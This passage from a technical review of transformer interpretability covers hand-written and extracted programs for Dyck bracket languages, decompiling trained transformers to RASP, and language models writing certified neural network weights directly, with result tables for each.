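The best networks were accurate but still made some errors, even though the test strings were short and the same length as those in training. One Dyck-2 program correctly labelled a prefix F because of a mismatched bracket, then wrongly labelled the next prefix P. The second average in the counting construction prevents this kind of mistake.

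Lee and colleagues also wrote programs by hand within the same restrictions. Their Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 programs each have six layers, compared with two and four in RASP, because the restricted operations do less per layer. Lee and colleagues don't claim that six is the minimum. The main experiment stopped at four layers, so they also trained six-layer networks. None of the five beat the best smaller network on Dyck-1, and one did on Dyck-2, by 0.75 percentage points, or 15 strings in 2,000.

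This comparison is somewhat unfair to the deeper networks, because the smaller ones had 240 attempts per task and the six-layer ones had five. It's also uncertain whether the six-layer networks could hold the hand-written programs. They have the same number of layers and heads, but Lee and colleagues point out that the lookup tables and variables must also be large enough. Still, the result shows that extra depth alone didn't lead training to an exact solution.

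The falling temperature may be part of the difficulty. On addition, one network got 90.5% of answers right while it could still mix variables, but the program extracted then got only 14.2%. On the double histogram, all five networks exceeded 99.8% partway through training, but only one ended at 100%. Lee and colleagues didn't trace such losses on the bracket tasks.

Reading the code was most useful for finding the cause of a specific error. One program that counts repeated symbols had a perfect test score but answered 6 for an input of seven 4s. Its code counted seven correctly, but the classifier had no label for 7 because no training example needed one. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs.

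For complicated tasks, code can be almost as hard to follow as weights. The program that sorts symbols by frequency has 2,145 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues found that on one input the program counted correctly but gave those counts the wrong influence on the answer. They could explain that mistake but not the program's overall algorithm.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

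A Transformer Program is readable because of its unusual architecture, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces simple programs. Earlier attempts to recover RASP code from weights mostly used models compiled by Tracr, which contain a clean program by design. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead started with small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way.

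Their method first rewrites the network as a very long program. The vector at each position is a sum of contributions that arrived by different routes through the attention heads. The method gives each route its own variable and, where possible, expresses that variable in terms of input symbols or positions instead of the network's unlabelled components. The program uses softmax, so it can reproduce the original attention exactly.

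The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent symbol, a one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer one becomes 16,201,616. The next step therefore replaces contributions with constants and keeps only those that affect the output, which shrinks both networks to the same three lines. In practice, the method prunes groups of routes before expanding them, so it never writes out all 16 million lines. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple rules, such as "attend where the key equals the query".

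Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program and the network gave the same answers at every position on at least 90% of inputs. The networks had trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, and the comparison used inputs of up to 150. For each of 17 formal languages, the researchers tried many settings and kept the network that did best on longer strings:

| Networks | Languages | Successfully decompiled |
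|---|---|---|
| Generalized to longer strings | 14 | 9 |
| Did not generalize | 3 | 0 |

These results support a conjecture that links length generalization to short programs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) studied this conjecture with RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The new evidence is more direct because the program comes from the trained weights rather than from a person who knows the task.

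Four of the languages have one type of bracket and a depth limit:

| Language | Layers and heads | Strings right at 101–150 symbols | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1, 2) | 1, 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Dyck-(1, 3) | 1, 1 | 100% | No |
| Dyck-(1, 4) | 1, 2 | 98.3% | Yes |
| Dyck-(1, 12) | 4, 2 | 97.4% | Yes |

The program for Dyck-(1, 4) is the shortest. It uses uniform attention to compute what share of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. It then permits:

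- an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of start markers
- a closing bracket if opening brackets outnumber closing ones
- the end of the string if the two are equal.

As in the earlier constructions, the start marker's share is the unit for measuring depth. After `((((`, the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The first two differ by four times the third, so the depth is 4 and the program forbids another opening bracket. After `(()`, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the depth is 1. Gradient descent therefore found the counting solution that a start marker makes possible, which Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks had lacked on Dyck-(1, 2).

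The programs for depths 2 and 12 are more complicated versions of the same algorithm, in which opening and closing brackets receive different amounts of attention. All three networks generalized to strings three times as long as those in training. Altabaa and colleagues reported failures with a depth limit of 4, but their test strings had up to 512 brackets, so the results are compatible.

The method can find only certain kinds of solution because it first replaces layer normalization with multiplication by a constant, and stops if this changes the network's answers too much. It failed on Dyck-(1, 3) for this reason, although the network got every test string right. The depth-matching generator by Yao and colleagues and the uniform-attention solution by Wen and colleagues both need normalization to restore signals that shrink with length. The method would probably reject a trained network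 that used either one in its original form, even though people can describe both algorithms in a few steps.

The experiments also included no language with several bracket types, so they couldn't show whether a network looks up the last open bracket. They show that some trained transformers count brackets when counting is enough. The best evidence for a lookup still comes from experiments in which Sharma and colleagues blocked attention links and Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified networks.

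People still have to interpret parts of the extracted programs. In the Dyck-(1, 4) program, the line that applies the three rules remains a learned function, and Huang and colleagues inferred the rules by inspecting its output on 11 sample inputs. Across all the published programs, the method replaced only 19% of the feed-forward operations with a named rule. A program can also meet the 90% standard while disagreeing with the network on one input in ten, and those inputs may be the difficult ones.

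### Weights written by language models

In 2026 language models began to write neural network weights directly, a job that people and compilers had done before. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported this in a blog post on November 2 and called the approach weight-space programming. Several papers followed that month, including WeightBench, which tests how well models read, repair and write weights on 42 tasks.

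In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether such networks are exactly correct. They gave a language model a plain-language task description and a fixed architecture, and it wrote a Python program that sets every weight, without seeing any training data. The certified networks are feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent and graph networks. None is a transformer or checks brackets, so the results don't apply directly to bracket transformers.

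The certificates rely on 32-bit floating-point numbers being exact for whole numbers up to 2²⁴, the same limit that constrains the parabola lookup. If a network's weights and inputs are whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to at most 2²⁴, every calculation is exact, whatever order the terms are added in. The same holds for fractions that are all multiples of a suitable power of two. Since there is then no rounding error, checking every input on a computer amounts to a proof.

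When there are too many inputs to check one by one, a network's structure can still make it possible to verify the network. One network tests the Luhn checksum, which detects typing errors in payment card numbers. Its running total can reach only 145 different states, so a program verified the network on all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers in a tenth of a second. A network that computes shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond it, as expected from the proof.

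Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 written networks as exact, one of them after correcting a single constant. They then generated 30 new descriptions with random details, such as invented calendars and check-digit rules. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exact networks for 25 of them on the first attempt, and its networks for the other five calculated taxes to within 11 cents. A smaller open model passed 23 of the 30 under the same scoring rules, and 25 when it had more time to think and could run its code.

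The comparison with gradient descent used the same architectures, so the written network had already shown that a solution exists:

| Task | Written network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Luhn checksum | 100% | 49.3–51.0%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Day of the week, in centuries absent from training | 100% | 0.6–15.4% |
| Roman numerals from 1,000, after training on 1–999 | 100% | 0% |
| Detecting check in chess | 100% | 88.9–89.1% |
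| Checking a completed Sudoku | 100% | 100% |

These failures have different causes. The Luhn checksum resembles parity because if even one digit is missing, the others give no information about whether the number is valid. The networks still performed at chance after training on ten million examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, across a family of similar checksums, the gradient barely depends on which checksum produced the labels.

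The calendar data contain no examples from some centuries. The inputs for those centuries are always zero during training, so their weights receive no useful gradient, and more examples from the same years wouldn't help. A description supplies the missing information because it states the rule for every century. The bracket networks trained by Li and colleagues had a similar problem, because their data fit both Nested and Equal-Count. A written definition of Dyck-1 would have ruled out Equal-Count.

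The Sudoku result shows the risk of concluding too quickly that training can't find a solution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first claimed that gradient descent couldn't learn this rule, but withdrew the claim when a lower learning rate, weight decay and 30,000 steps on fresh grids produced perfect networks. The chess result may also reflect limited training, since those networks had only 20,000 positions to learn from.

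The comparison separates expressivity from learnability more cleanly than most of the bracket experiments do. When a trained bracket network fails on long strings, its architecture and number format may not allow an exact solution. Here a certified network of the same shape shows that an exact solution exists, so the failure must come from the data or the training. The comparison doesn't show that writing weights is a better way to learn, because the language model is given the rule, while gradient descent has to infer it from examples.
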